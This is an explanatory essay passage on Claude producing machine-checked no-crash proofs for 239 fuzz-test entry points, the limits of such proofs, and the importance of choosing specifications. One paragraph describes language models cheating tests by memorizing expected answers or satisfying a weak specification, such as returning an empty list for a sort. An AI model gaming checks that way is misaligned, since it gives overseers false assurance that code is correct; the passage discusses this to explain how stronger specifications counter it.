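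EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 fuzz-test entry points, that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could prove anything.

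The proofs are about the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler, which the seL4 team had to trust in 2009. They still depend on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and they cover only the parts of a library that the entry points use.

Amodei now runs Anthropic, and one of the project's authors is Nicholas Carlini, who had measured adversarial training with the developers of Reluplex in 2017. But the result doesn't contradict what Amodei's group wrote in 2016, which was about systems that learn. The 123 libraries are ordinary programs. Their source code has a structure that a proof can follow, and "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. The project doesn't prove anything about Claude's own network.

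The property is also weak. An image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy it, as long as it exited normally. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar point about an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate one of the company's software tools into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, considered this a very good way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct. They wrote that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

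Proofs that take little effort to produce may also help with one of the learning-centered problems. A language model that learns to program by passing tests can cheat by memorizing the expected answers. Dalrymple noted that cheating is harder with a proof checker, because the code has to be right in all cases. If the task is to sort a list and the only requirement is that the output be in ascending order, memorized answers fail, but a program that always returns an empty list passes. The requirement also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input.

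That second condition is easy to add for sorting. For larger systems, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to inspect. Safeguarded AI is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification before anyone relies on the proof.
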